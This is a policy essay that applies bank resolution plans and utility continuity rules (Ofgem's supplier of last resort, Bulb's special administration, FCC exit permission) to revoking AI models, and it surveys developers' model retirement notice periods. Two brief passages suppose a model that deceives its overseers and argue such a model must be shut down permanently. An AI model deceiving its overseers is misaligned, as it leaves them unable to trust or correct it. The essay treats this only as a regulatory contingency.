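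Many of the obstacles the map reveals are in contracts. A software supplier may have the right to end its contract when the bank fails. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 Resolution Report* (2026), authorities often use legal powers to stop suppliers from ending contracts during a resolution, and they encourage clauses that let a buyer take the contracts over. The bank may also prepare an agreement for the old company to keep supplying services to the new owner temporarily. Other obstacles lie in the bank's structure, and under the Key Attributes, authorities should be able to order changes to it. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, lacked this power when Credit Suisse failed in 2023 and could only make a badly organised bank hold more capital or cash.

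In the last step, the authorities move the critical functions to a buyer. They list possible bidders in advance and leave unattractive loans out of the sale. Those loans stay with the old company, as do its shareholders and the lenders who will bear the losses. If no buyer is ready, the authorities can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank whose managers they appoint, to run the business until they can sell it.

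In the United States this is the job of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of failed banks. It requires detailed plans from banks with at least $100 billion in assets and shorter filings from those with between $50 billion and $100 billion. In April 2025 it narrowed the required contents of the plans to the information it most needs to sell a bank over a weekend, or to run one briefly while looking for a buyer.

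The authorities can also keep the bank open and turn debt into shares, which is known as a bail-in. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, financed by $85 billion of deposits, $10 billion of bonds and $5 billion of shareholders' money, and it loses $8 billion. The authorities cancel the shares, which covers $5 billion, and the bondholders lose the other $3 billion. Their remaining $7 billion becomes new shares. The bank has $92 billion in assets and still owes its depositors $85 billion, but its former bondholders now own it.

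### The record before 2023

The reforms also included higher capital requirements and closer supervision. In 2021 the Financial Stability Board published an evaluation of them, which found that large banks had become more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Investors seemed to regard the reforms as credible. But authorities had resolved few banks in the previous decade, so the Board relied on indirect evidence, such as how likely investors thought they were to lose money if a bank failed. Investors can be wrong about what a government will do in a crisis, but their expectation of losses is still valuable if it makes banks more careful.

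The resolution of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with €147 billion in assets, went as intended. In June 2017 the European authorities imposed its losses on shareholders and holders of its riskier bonds and sold the bank to Santander. The Financial Stability Board lists 19 banks with more than $10 billion in assets that authorities have resolved or supported since 2016. In 14 of these cases, however, a government, central bank or state-owned investor supplied money, gave guarantees or took the bank over. Seven of the 14 were in China or Russia, where the state is already heavily involved in banking. But four were in Italy, which had the same European rules as Spain.

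### Five failures in the spring of 2023

The largest test came in the spring of 2023. The details below come mainly from the Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023).

| Bank | Plan before the crisis | What the authorities did | What happened to shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank (US) | First plan filed in December 2022, still under review | Ran it as a bridge bank and sold it after two weeks | Lost their investment |
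| Signature Bank (US) | None yet; first plan due in June 2023 | Ran it as a bridge bank and sold most of it after one week | Lost their investment |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK | Ordinary insolvency | Sold it to HSBC for £1 over a weekend | The American parent lost its investment |
| First Republic (US) | Third plan filed around December 2022, still under review | Closed it and sold it to JPMorgan Chase the same day | Lost their investment |
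| Credit Suisse | Bail-in | Arranged a takeover by UBS | Received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares |

#### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. On 8 March it announced that it had lost about $1.8 billion selling bonds. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were about to withdraw another $100 billion when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

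The FDIC at first followed its normal rules, protecting insured deposits in full and promising the other depositors a partial payment within a week. Any further payment would depend on how much the bank's assets sold for. Two days later the government decided that this could set off runs on similar banks. It invoked an exception for systemic risk, which allowed the FDIC to protect every depositor, and the FDIC set up a bridge bank. The exception needs the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. They all agreed within a weekend. An AI regulator that had promised not to spare unprepared businesses might abandon the promise just as quickly, even if the law made exceptions difficult.

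The government was firmer with the bank itself. Shareholders lost their investment, unsecured lenders took losses and most senior executives lost their jobs. Other banks had to pay for protecting uninsured deposits, at a cost the FDIC estimated at $14.2 billion for SVB. This is a fairly encouraging precedent for AI, because revocation is meant to influence the developer, and SVB's owners lost money even though its customers didn't. The drawback is collective moral hazard, since customers who had spread their money among several banks gained nothing by it.

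On Friday 10 March, the Bank of England announced that it planned to let SVB's British subsidiary go through insolvency, having found that it performed no critical functions. But the subsidiary's customers were concentrated in British technology companies, and officials looked for a way to keep their accounts open. The announcement attracted buyers, and by Monday HSBC owned the bank. A list of critical functions can therefore miss a service that one industry depends on but that looks unimportant in general.

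#### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse was a much larger bank with a much better plan. FINMA had given its resolution planning full marks months before it failed, according to Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023). The bank still had plenty of capital when it failed. FINMA (2023) blames the bank's poorly executed strategy, repeated scandals and management errors, which led clients to withdraw their money.

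FINMA had begun preparing intensively in the summer of 2022. It valued Credit Suisse twice, agreed the steps with foreign regulators and cut the time it would need to carry out the plan from seven to ten days down to five. On Saturday 18 March 2023 it sent those regulators near-final documents. The plan would have wiped out the shareholders, written off CHF 16 billion of the riskiest bonds and turned another CHF 57 billion of bonds into shares. Credit Suisse would have reopened on Monday with new managers and core capital of about 44 percent of its risk-weighted assets, far above any regulatory minimum.

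Instead, on Sunday, the Swiss government backed a takeover by UBS and issued an emergency decree that denied both banks' shareholders a vote. Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion in UBS shares, while holders of its riskiest bonds lost everything, although shareholders are normally supposed to lose first. The government promised to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. UBS gave up that guarantee in August, and the government earned about CHF 200 million in fees, so the rescue cost taxpayers nothing, although they had carried a risk.

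The Expert Group on Banking Stability's *The need for reform after the demise of Credit Suisse* (2023), a review commissioned by the Swiss finance ministry, examines three worries about the plan. American securities law might have required the new shares to be registered, which nobody could do over a weekend. Losses on the bonds might have frightened investors in other banks. Customers might have kept leaving even after the bank had new capital.

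Most of the people the expert group interviewed thought the danger to other banks was much less serious than Swiss officials did. Thirteen large investors told the Financial Stability Board that they had expected a resolution. But they all said this after the crisis, and the officials had to decide while American banks were failing. The expert group accepts that a more pessimistic view was also reasonable.

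### Wider choices and abandoned plans

The Financial Stability Board concluded that the episode supported its framework, because the plan gave Switzerland "an executable alternative" to the takeover. FINMA says it would have carried out the plan on Sunday if the banks had not agreed to the takeover. Its chief executive, Urban Angehrn, argued that the authorities had options that "simply did not exist ten years ago", Swissinfo reported. The plan may also have helped the government negotiate, since it would have left Credit Suisse's shareholders with nothing.

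Others doubt that governments will ever use such plans on the largest banks. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) points out that the Credit Suisse takeover contradicted a central principle of the reforms, that taxpayers should not have to save failing banks. *Post-turmoil bank failure management*, a speech published by the Bank for International Settlements, describes the Swiss response as a series of ad hoc measures outside the resolution framework. The expert group thought officials were probably more cautious because nobody had resolved a bank of this kind before. Some of its interviewees said foreign regulators had become less confident that Switzerland would carry out its plan for UBS.

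These cases support the optimists' view that services can be kept running, but also the sceptics' doubts about imposing losses. In all five cases customers could soon use their accounts again. In the three cases where the authorities had announced or prepared a harsher outcome, they replaced it with a gentler one within days. Those changes benefited SVB's large depositors, SVB's British customers and Credit Suisse's investors. An AI regulator should expect the same pressure to soften its plans, especially the first time it revokes a popular model. It would be more likely to carry out a plan that spared customers and imposed losses only on the developer's owners.

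The takeover also made a future Swiss banking crisis harder to resolve, because UBS is now the country's only global bank and no other large Swiss bank could take it over. AI development could become more concentrated in the same way. If one of two leading developers lost its licence and its customers moved to the other, the regulator would find it much harder to revoke the second developer's licence.

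The official lessons are mostly practical. Authorities need a public source of emergency cash, more than one way to carry out a resolution, legal questions settled in advance, and practice. SVB had not tested whether it could borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it struggled to do so when customers began to leave. Switzerland is still changing its rules. The Swiss National Bank (2026) welcomed government proposals in August that would require banks to prepare collateral for emergency loans and let FINMA intervene earlier. *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS* (Siegert, 2026) covers a Senate vote in September on how much capital UBS must hold against its foreign subsidiaries.

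### A resolution plan for an AI developer

A similar plan for an AI developer would begin with a register of critical downstream uses. The three tests for banks carry over quite well. Using a model to block stolen cards at night, as the bank does, would clearly meet the first test, impact. For the second, supply, the regulator would ask whether another model had passed the bank's tests and could handle its volume. For the third, which concerns the particular developer, the regulator would ask how many other card issuers use the same model. The use would belong on the register if 40 percent of issuers relied on the model, but probably not if only one small bank did.

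The developer could not compile this register alone, because it often can't see who uses its model through a vendor or cloud provider. Downstream businesses would have to report their critical uses, and the regulator would have to combine the reports from all developers. Some banks' exit plans for technology suppliers could provide part of the information. The British SVB case suggests the regulator should also look for industries where many small uses depend on one model.

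The plan would also cover the developer's own shared services, including the system that checks customers' keys, the stored records of past calls and the fine-tuned models on the developer's servers. If a revocation closed the whole account system, customers might be unable to retrieve the examples they had used for fine-tuning, which they would need to adapt another model. The regulator could avoid this by ordering the developer to stop answering calls but keep the account system open for 90 days.

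Each critical use would need a named substitute and enough computing capacity to run it. If every hospital names the same rival model, each plan may look sound on its own, but the rival could run out of capacity when all of them switch on the same day. Computing capacity is harder to supply in an emergency than money, because a central bank can lend a failing bank as much of its currency as it chooses, but nobody can produce thousands of AI chips over a weekend. The nearest equivalent is to reserve capacity in advance, which somebody would have to pay for. Other developers could share the cost through a levy, much as American banks paid for SVB's depositors.

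Contracts would have to remain in force during the suspension. A cloud provider should not be allowed to cut off a developer merely because a regulator has intervened, since customers might still need their data. The supplier of the substitute should agree in advance on a price and a minimum capacity, and a business that handles personal data should already have permission to send it to that supplier. However, a contract could not require the developer to keep serving a model that the government had ordered it to turn off.

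Finally, businesses would rehearse by moving real work to the substitute, first for an hour and later for a full day. Bank regulators increasingly emphasize such tests, and the EU's Single Resolution Board issued guidance on them in September 2025. For AI, rehearsals would also give the regulator measured switching times in place of companies' estimates.

A plan that covered only critical uses could still change the regulator's decision. In the earlier 120-day case, immediate withdrawal cost $2,400 million and never revoking cost $1,825 million. Suppose that critical uses account for $8 million of the $20 million daily loss and that planning cuts their switching time to five days. Immediate withdrawal then costs $40 million for those uses and $1,440 million for the rest. The total of $1,480 million is less than the cost of never revoking, so the threat to revoke becomes credible again. Under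 these assumptions, the plan only has to cover uses that together account for more than a quarter of the daily loss.

One part of such a plan, the backup systems, already appears in O'Brien and colleagues' report and in the American kill-switch bill.

A register could also do harm. The Financial Stability Board warns that customers should not rely on a function more heavily because authorities have labelled it critical. A hospital on the register might stop paying for its own fallback because it expects the regulator to protect it. A developer might seek out hospitals and payment companies as customers because serving them would make revocation harder. The regulator could limit both problems by requiring anyone who uses the model for critical work to have a tested substitute.

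### An unfit developer or a dangerous model

Credit Suisse's clients had lost confidence in the people running the bank, but most of its accounts and loans were sound, so another bank could take them over. The equivalent in AI is a developer that has hidden security breaches from the regulator, or gone bankrupt, but whose model has no known faults. The regulator could revoke the developer's licence and appoint a bridge operator to run the same weights under new management until it found a buyer. Customers would get the same answers and might not have to change their code.

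A cloud provider that already runs the model would be the obvious candidate, because it has the weights, the servers and many of the customers. It would still need the developer's safety filters and some of the staff who maintain them. The regulator would need a legal right to transfer the weights, which are probably the developer's most valuable property. If the price gave shareholders the full value of the model, losing the licence would cost them little, and the threat of losing it would give them less reason to insist on careful management. They should probably be paid only what is left after the developer has met its other obligations, including compensation to people it has harmed.

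Transferring a model to a bridge operator doesn't help if the model itself is dangerous. A model that deceives the people who oversee it, or reliably explains how to make a pathogen, will do the same under a new operator. A bank's rescuers can transfer the good accounts and leave the bad loans in the old company, but the weights that make a model useful for blocking stolen cards may be the same ones that make it dangerous. In that case, the regulator has to turn the model off and can preserve only its function, by having another model, an older program or staff at the bank that used the model block stolen cards instead.

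Some dangers fall in between. If the danger comes from malicious users, a bridge operator could keep serving a short list of approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If the danger is one ability that a filter can reliably block, the operator could add the filter and serve everyone. But the regulator may not know on the first day which kind of danger it faces. It may also suspect that the developer's other models share the fault, which would make them unsafe substitutes. For the most critical uses, the plan should therefore name a substitute from a different developer, even when a bridge operator seems the more likely solution.

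Moving a function to another model is also harder than moving a bank account. A dollar is worth the same at any bank, so SVB's customers did not have to check whether their deposits still worked after First Citizens bought the bank. Household electricity is similar, because the power is the same whichever company sends the bill. But two fraud-detection models may classify the same card payment differently, and a bank switching between them would have to find out how often that happens before relying on the new one.

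## Utility rules that keep service running when a supplier loses its licence

When a British energy supplier collapses, its customers keep their power and a different company bills them. Regulators of energy, water and telephones protect customers from a supplier's departure by transferring them to another supplier, putting an administrator in charge of the failing company, or forbidding a company to leave without permission. All three measures are based on an old legal obligation called the duty to serve.

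### The duty to serve

A utility with a duty to serve must supply everyone in its area who asks, on reasonable terms, and keep supplying them. Jermyn and Zimmerman (2025), in *Utilities’ Duty to Serve in an Era of End-Use Electrification*, trace the duty to English judges' treatment of mills and ferries. Mills and ferries cost so much to build that a second was rarely practical, so the owner of the only one could overcharge people or turn them away. Judges accepted the monopoly but required the owner to serve anyone who came. American courts later applied the duty to railroads, which had been giving Standard Oil and other favoured customers lower rates, and to water, gas and telephone companies.

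By the end of the 20th century, a utility's duty to serve required it to connect new customers, give them adequate service, and continue that service. Every American state now has a statute on this duty. The utility must sometimes serve customers at a loss, and in return it gets a monopoly in its territory. Jermyn and Zimmerman stress that the duty has limits, set by legislators, regulators and courts.

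AI developers have no comparable duty. A developer can retire a model whenever its contracts allow, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

Households in Britain choose among competing energy suppliers, none of which has to stay in business to serve them. If a supplier fails, the regulator, Ofgem, can order any other licensed supplier to take over its customers, so the industry as a whole is in effect obliged to continue the service.

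### Transfer to a supplier of last resort

The company that takes over is called the "supplier of last resort". Ofgem's *Guidance on supplier of last resort and energy supply company administration orders* (2016) sets out the procedure, and Ofgem's *Appointment of British Gas Trading Limited as Supplier of Last Resort* (2026) explains how the regulator applied it to Tomato Energy. Tomato had about 15,000 household customers when it went bust on 5 November 2025, according to MoneySavingExpert (2025).

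1. Warning. A supplier must give Ofgem and the government at least 14 days' notice before it enters most insolvency proceedings. Ofgem would rather see the business sold privately, and intervenes if that isn't possible. Tomato told Ofgem in October that it was in severe financial difficulty.
2. Bids. Ofgem sends other suppliers a summary of the customers involved and usually gives them four to six hours to answer its questions. Five suppliers responded about Tomato, but only a minority of them volunteered. Ofgem can appoint an unwilling company, though not one that would then struggle to supply its existing customers.
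3. Revocation. Ofgem can revoke an insolvent supplier's licence with 24 hours' notice, and the new supplier's appointment always starts at the same moment. British Gas took over from Tomato on 9 November, four days after the collapse.
4. Automatic contracts. Customers get a contract with the new supplier without signing anything. Its price can cover only reasonable costs and a reasonable profit, and they can leave without paying a fee. The appointment lasts six months at most, after which the company keeps the customers who have stayed.

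A larger transfer took about as long. Rebel Energy announced on 1 April 2025 that it would stop trading, and British Gas took over its 90,000 customers on 6 April, according to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025).

In this system, revoking the licence is part of how Ofgem protects customers. Ofgem describes revocation as "necessary for the SoLR arrangements to come into effect", so concern for customers gives it no reason to delay. But because these suppliers had already failed, their cases don't show that Ofgem would find it as easy to revoke the licence of a large, profitable supplier that had broken the rules.

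#### What the failures of 2021–22 cost

The system faced its hardest test when wholesale gas prices rose nearly six-fold during 2021. Between July 2021 and May 2022, 29 suppliers failed. Ofgem transferred the customers of 28 of them, nearly 2.4 million people, according to *The energy supplier market* (2022), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. Almost nobody lost supply. Fewer than 100 households with prepayment meters told the charity Citizens Advice that they had been cut off while waiting for a new supplier.

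The transfers were still expensive. In May 2022, Ofgem's best estimate of the total was £2.7 billion:

| Cost | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Buying energy for more than customers could be charged under the price cap | £1,993m |
| Failed suppliers' missed payments towards renewable energy | £296m |
| Honouring money that customers had paid in advance | £217m |
| Financing | £127m |
| Setting up and moving accounts, and other running costs | £44m |

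Moving the accounts cost less than £20 per customer. Most of the rest was the cost of buying energy at crisis prices. The new suppliers recovered their extra costs through a levy on household bills across the country, and the whole £2.7 billion came to about £94 per customer. Customers of failed suppliers also lost their old tariffs, which cost them an estimated average of £30 a month until their original contracts would have ended. Some lost arrangements for repaying debts gradually.

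Ofgem's *Last Resort Supply Payment claims minded-to positions 2025* defends the levy as a way to keep suppliers willing to take on failed suppliers' customers. The levy may not always be enough, since suppliers told the National Audit Office that they might refuse these customers in future if prices stayed volatile. An AI regulator could face the same reluctance if several models shared a fault and their customers all needed a new developer at once.

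Easy transfers also seem to have made Ofgem less careful about whom it licensed. Failures before 2021 had cost consumers very little, and Ofgem concentrated on limiting disruption from failures instead of preventing them. It set what it called a "low bar" for new suppliers and had not formally refused an application since 2002. Many of the companies that failed had little money of their own and relied on customers' advance payments to operate.

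The owners of failed suppliers didn't always bear the cost. Some suppliers had contracts to buy energy at old, low prices. When they failed, the value of those contracts went to their creditors and, if enough was left, to their shareholders, while the public paid for replacement energy at the new price. In August 2025 Ofgem announced that failed suppliers' remaining assets would help to pay for moving their customers, according to SmartestEnergy's *Failed energy suppliers to meet costs of customer transfer* (2025). A levy to help customers of a revoked AI developer would need a similar rule from the start, or other developers' customers would pay for the carelessness of that developer's owners.

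### An administrator who keeps the company running

The 29th supplier, Bulb, had about 1.6 million customers. The government judged that technical constraints prevented splitting them among several suppliers, and that moving them all to one would concentrate the market. Ofgem also estimated that a transfer would cost £1.3 billion, compared with £1.0 billion to £1.1 billion for special administration.

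A special administrator of an energy supplier has to keep supplying customers, at the lowest practicable cost, until somebody rescues the company, buys it or takes over its customers. An administrator in an ordinary insolvency works for the company's creditors. The special regime was first used on 24 November 2021, when a court appointed administrators for the supplier Bulb. Officials had already planned for the collapse of a large supplier, obtained approval for the spending and lined up financial advisers. Bulb's customers kept their supply and their existing terms.

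The government paid for this and took a large risk on energy prices. It bought energy at market rates because it considered fixing prices in advance too close to speculation. In November 2022, official forecasters put the gross cost at £6.5 billion. The estimate later fell to £3.02 billion, mainly because energy became cheaper, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Bulb Energy*.

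Octopus Energy agreed to buy Bulb in October 2022 and to repay the government for Bulb customers' energy at a rate based on the price cap. Wholesale prices fell, and the government made almost £1.3 billion on this arrangement, enough to cover all but £6 million of the administration's remaining cost, according to City AM's *Octopus to repay £3bn of Bulb nationalisation costs after supplier’s collapse*. Octopus made its last payment on 30 September 2024 and says the government made a £1.5 billion profit, but that figure seems to leave out the cost of running Bulb before the sale. If prices had risen instead, the government could have recovered its losses from everyone's energy bills.

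Administration makes it easier to remove a company's owners because customers don't have to switch suppliers. It also gives the authorities time to look for a buyer, although in Bulb's case all the customers went to one rival anyway. But the administrator must keep supplying the same product. For AI, administration would therefore suit cases where the developer is unfit but its model is sound, as a bridge operator would.

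#### Thames Water

The government has the power to take control of Thames Water, which serves 16 million people, but has struggled to use that power. The company has polluted rivers, lost drinking water through leaks and run up debts of £19.81 billion. Its customers can't switch to another water company. In 2024, after shareholders cancelled their investments, the water regulator, Ofwat, placed the company under closer supervision.

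A special administrator could run Thames Water much as Bulb's administrators ran Bulb. In September 2026, a committee of MPs argued that this prospect should be "a credible threat" to water companies' owners. But according to the EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), the law is so vague about poor performance that insolvency appears to be the only practical trigger for special administration. A government that acted on performance alone would risk a long legal fight. Good Law Project, a campaign group, accuses ministers in *Thames Water* (2026) of misstating the law on taking public control of the company.

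Fines have also become less effective. Thames Water will probably incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, and every fine leaves it with less money for repairs, which leads to more failures and more fines. The MPs call this a "doom loop". The company's creditors have offered to rescue it in return for relief from fines. The committee urged the government to refuse, because the public would see the deal as a reward for failure.

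In early December 2026, Ofwat had still not decided on the creditors' plan, which Thames Water's board had recommended (Wraight, 2026, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*). The plan would raise £3.5 billion from new shares and more than £6.5 billion in loans, and creditors would write off £6.4 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Thames Water Debt Reaches £19.81 Billion as Ofwat Reviews Rescue Plan*).

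The unclear law and the expense of intervening are better explanations for the delay, because the government would have to fund the company until it found a buyer. Fear of losing the water supply is an unlikely reason, since water would keep flowing under an administrator. An AI regulator with an excellent continuity plan could face delays for the same reasons. Its statute would have to define how badly a developer must behave before the regulator can step in, and somebody would have to pay the developer's computing bills during the intervention.

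### Permission to leave

The rules on transfer and administration apply once a company is in trouble. Other rules stop a company from withdrawing a service it no longer wants to provide.

Under section 214 of the US Communications Act, a telephone company can't end service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) certifies that this won't harm present or future "public convenience and necessity". The FCC considers how much people need the service and whether they have an adequate alternative. Under the rules in force in mid-2025, the company had to notify its customers, and the FCC usually approved the request automatically after 31 or 60 days unless it objected. The company paid to keep the old network running in the meantime. In July 2025 the FCC began an overhaul to make such exits easier, arguing that companies could invest the money they were spending on ageing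 copper lines in new networks.

Section 214 restricts companies, but the government can still end a service itself. In October 2021 the FCC revoked China Telecom Americas' permission to operate in the United States, on national security grounds, and gave it 60 days to stop. The agency also promised the company's mobile customers a guide to their other options. This case is closer than any of the British ones to revoking a working AI developer's licence, because the company was not insolvent. But its customers could choose from several larger networks, so the revocation risked little disruption.

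#### Power plants that cannot close

The owner of an old power plant may want to close it before the local grid can manage without it. The grid operator can offer a reliability contract, which pays the owner to keep the plant available until new power lines or other plants can replace it. Brandon Shores, a coal plant near Baltimore, was due to close in June 2025 but has a contract to stay open until May 2029 while companies build new transmission lines. Local electricity customers pay about $145 million a year for this. The owner had agreed with the Sierra Club, an environmental group, to stop burning coal there by the end of 2025. The contract prolongs pollution that the owner had promised to end, though it has a closing date and is tied to a specific replacement, the new lines.

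The federal Energy Secretary can also order a plant to run temporarily in an emergency, such as an electricity shortage, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. On 23 May 2025 the Department of Energy ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. The order lasted 90 days, but the department kept renewing it, and the plant was still open in 2026. By the end of September 2025 the net cost had reached about $80 million, which federal regulators allowed the owner to recover from electricity customers across much of the Midwest. Michigan's attorney general challenged the order in court, arguing that there was no emergency.

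By the start of 2026 the department had issued similar orders for plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. The Colorado unit, at the Craig power station, had already broken down, so its owners faced the cost of repairing a unit they wanted to close.

These powers make it harder to remove a harmful supplier. In the cost model, a ban on closure until customers have switched rules out immediate withdrawal. The ban helps if giving notice would be cheaper anyway. But with a switching time of 120 days and expected harm of $50 million a day, it would add $3,600 million to the cost. The cost could rise further if businesses delay switching because they believe the model can't close until they switch. A renewable order like the one for Campbell gives them good reason to believe this.

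An exit rule for AI could copy the better feature of the Baltimore contract and allow an extension only with a named replacement and a final date. It should also leave the regulator free to order an immediate shutdown, as section 214 left the FCC free to revoke a licence.

### Why models are harder to transfer than electricity

Tomato Energy was a retailer that bought electricity from others and billed customers for it. The closest equivalent in AI is a software vendor or cloud provider that resells a developer's model. If that reseller lost its licence, another could provide the same model and realistically take over the customers within days.

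A dangerous model is more like a power plant than an electricity supplier, because the danger comes from the thing that produces the service. But businesses would have to test a replacement model, which households don't have to do when their electricity comes from a different plant. Moving the accounts was the cheapest part of the British transfers, but the equivalent step could therefore be the most expensive for AI. Businesses would also do most of that work themselves, so a levy that repaid only the new developer would leave out much of the cost.

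Energy suppliers already share the systems needed to transfer customers. Every meter has a number, network companies know which supplier is responsible for it, and all suppliers follow the same rules for taking over an account. Bidders have only four to six hours to respond, so this information must exist beforehand. An AI regulator asking developers to take over ten thousand businesses would have no equivalent records of what those businesses used the old model for.

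Automatic contracts would also cause trouble. A household loses little if Ofgem picks its next supplier, but a hospital couldn't let a regulator send its patients' records to a developer the hospital had never approved. A weaker rule might work, in which the regulator requires another developer to accept any stranded business that asks, at a capped price for six months.

### Continuous service and safety

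Utility law has had to balance a duty to serve against a power to stop service for safety. Alaska's statute, for example, requires service to be both "safe" and "reasonably continuous", according to the Building Decarbonization Coalition's *Obligation to Serve in Every State*. California lets electricity companies turn off lines in dry, windy weather because a damaged line could start a wildfire. In October 2019, Pacific Gas and Electric cut power to more than 700,000 homes and businesses for this reason, and was heavily criticised for how it handled the shutdown.

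Such interruptions end when the wind drops, and the same electricity supply resumes. A model that deceives its overseers may never be safe to restore, so its developer would need a permanent exemption from the duty. If the law were unclear about this, the duty would be worse than none at all, because a developer that discovered the problem might leave the model running while its lawyers worked out whether it could legally be turned off.

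A statute could avoid this by requiring permission only for commercial retirements, such as closing an old model to save money. Developers could still suspend a model for safety and explain why afterwards. Some would be tempted to call an unprofitable model dangerous, but the regulator could deter this by asking for evidence within a few days and fining any developer that had invented the danger. The risk of false safety claims seems smaller than the risk of delaying a suspension in a real emergency.

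### Models as neutral platforms or public utilities

Several writers want to apply parts of utility law to AI models, mostly to protect businesses from developers' commercial decisions. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) starts with Windsurf, whose coding tool relied on Anthropic's Claude. In 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf, Anthropic gave the company five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors. Anthropic also had its own coding product, so it stood to gain from Windsurf's difficulties.

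Ramzanali and Rajan would forbid developers to discriminate unreasonably between similar customers in access, price, speed or quality. A developer could still sell different levels of service and refuse customers for reasons such as unlawful activity or security risks. In their view, the rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf.

Neutrality of this kind would hardly restrict revocation, because a developer that turns a model off for everyone on a government's orders is treating its customers alike. Lists of approved customers are more likely to cause disputes. A hospital and a games company are plainly in different situations, but a cybersecurity firm left off the list might sue if its closest competitor was on it. Exempting restrictions ordered by a regulator from the law would reduce this risk.

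The proposal might even make revocation easier, because it would also stop developers from charging customers extra for switching or for using several companies' models. But a start-up that no longer feared being cut off by a developer, as Windsurf was, might feel safe building everything on one model, and the proposal would not protect it if the government withdrew that model.

Full utility regulation would go further. Ramzanali and Rajan cite Matt Huber and Holly Buck, who suggest governments could force large AI systems "to provide reasonable rates and access". Those two requirements are compatible with revocation. The danger comes from the rest of traditional utility regulation, which gives a company a monopoly and requires it to continue its service. Some scholars think AI models have features of a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. If a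 government accepted that argument and protected a single developer from competition, businesses would have no close substitute, and the regulator could end up in Ofwat's position with Thames Water.

Price regulation could also make the regulator responsible for the developer's finances. Ofgem has to consider whether energy companies can finance their licensed activities. A regulator with the same responsibility for an AI developer might hesitate to revoke the model that earned most of the developer's revenue. But an AI regulator could adopt special administration and the levy for moving customers without creating a monopoly, since Britain uses both in an energy market where suppliers compete.

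## Mandatory notice before a model is retired

In the cost model, 120 days' notice cut the cost of withdrawing a dangerous model from $2,400 million to $600 million, assuming that every business switched before the deadline. Developers already give notice when they retire models for their own reasons, but *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) found that about four in five of the software projects it studied replaced a retired model only after its shutdown date. A law that only set a notice period might therefore achieve much less than the cost model suggests.

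### What developers promise now

Developers offer generally available models for ordinary business use. They release preview models early and may withdraw them quickly. The terms below come from OpenAI's November 2026 policy, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*. They also include the terms of two cloud companies that resell models, Amazon (from AWS's *Model lifecycle*) and Microsoft (from 2025). The two-week figure for Google comes from Kim.

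| Company | Generally available models | Preview models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, or 3 months for specialised variants and image models | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | 60 days | – |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date, about a year after release | 2 weeks |
| Amazon Bedrock, for models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for the rest | – |
| Microsoft | 60 days | 30 days before an upgrade |

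Anthropic has kept to its minimum notice period. It gave customers about six months to leave Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 in 2025, but has given only 60 to 62 days' notice for every retirement announced since December 2025. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, such as 9 June 2027 for Fable 5.

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions from the API on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice instead of the six its policy normally requires. The policy allows a faster timeline for safety or compliance reasons, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave no reason. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice". OpenAI has also changed the policy. Between August and November 2026, it added image models to the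 exceptions to the six-month rule listed in its *Deprecations*, and on 10 November it gave customers three months to stop using gpt-image-2.

Google has been harder to predict. On 18 September 2026, it told customers that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". It announced the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash 45 days later. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements, shows that customers then had 29 days before the two models became unavailable. Earlier that year, Google had given 11 days' notice before retiring Gemini 3 Pro Preview, less than its two-week minimum.

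Google often redirects calls instead of letting them fail. Since 8 October, for example, a business that asks for Gemini 3.7 Flash has received answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced this on the day it took effect, eight weeks after launching the older model. The business's product keeps running, but on a model the business may not have tested. Redirection can also break a product. Google warned customers leaving Gemini 2.5 Pro that its replacement handles some requests differently, so old code might not work with it.

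Customers who buy through a cloud company may have a different deadline. Anthropic tells them to look up the date for their own platform and not to rely on receiving an email. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one Google service listed no shutdown date for that model while another listed 20 October 2026. The insurer whose claims assistant reaches a model through a vendor and a cloud provider would probably get no notice unless one of them passed it on.

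The simplest argument for a legally required notice period is that a developer can rewrite or ignore a voluntary promise. Neither Article 93 of the EU's AI Act nor the American kill-switch bill sets a minimum notice period.

### When projects replace a retired model

Kim searched GitHub for commits (saved changes to a project's code) in which programmers moved away from a model that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. After removing automated updates and changes that moved a project to the old model, Kim matched 5,139 commits to an official retirement. Of those, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could compare the commit dates with the shutdown dates.

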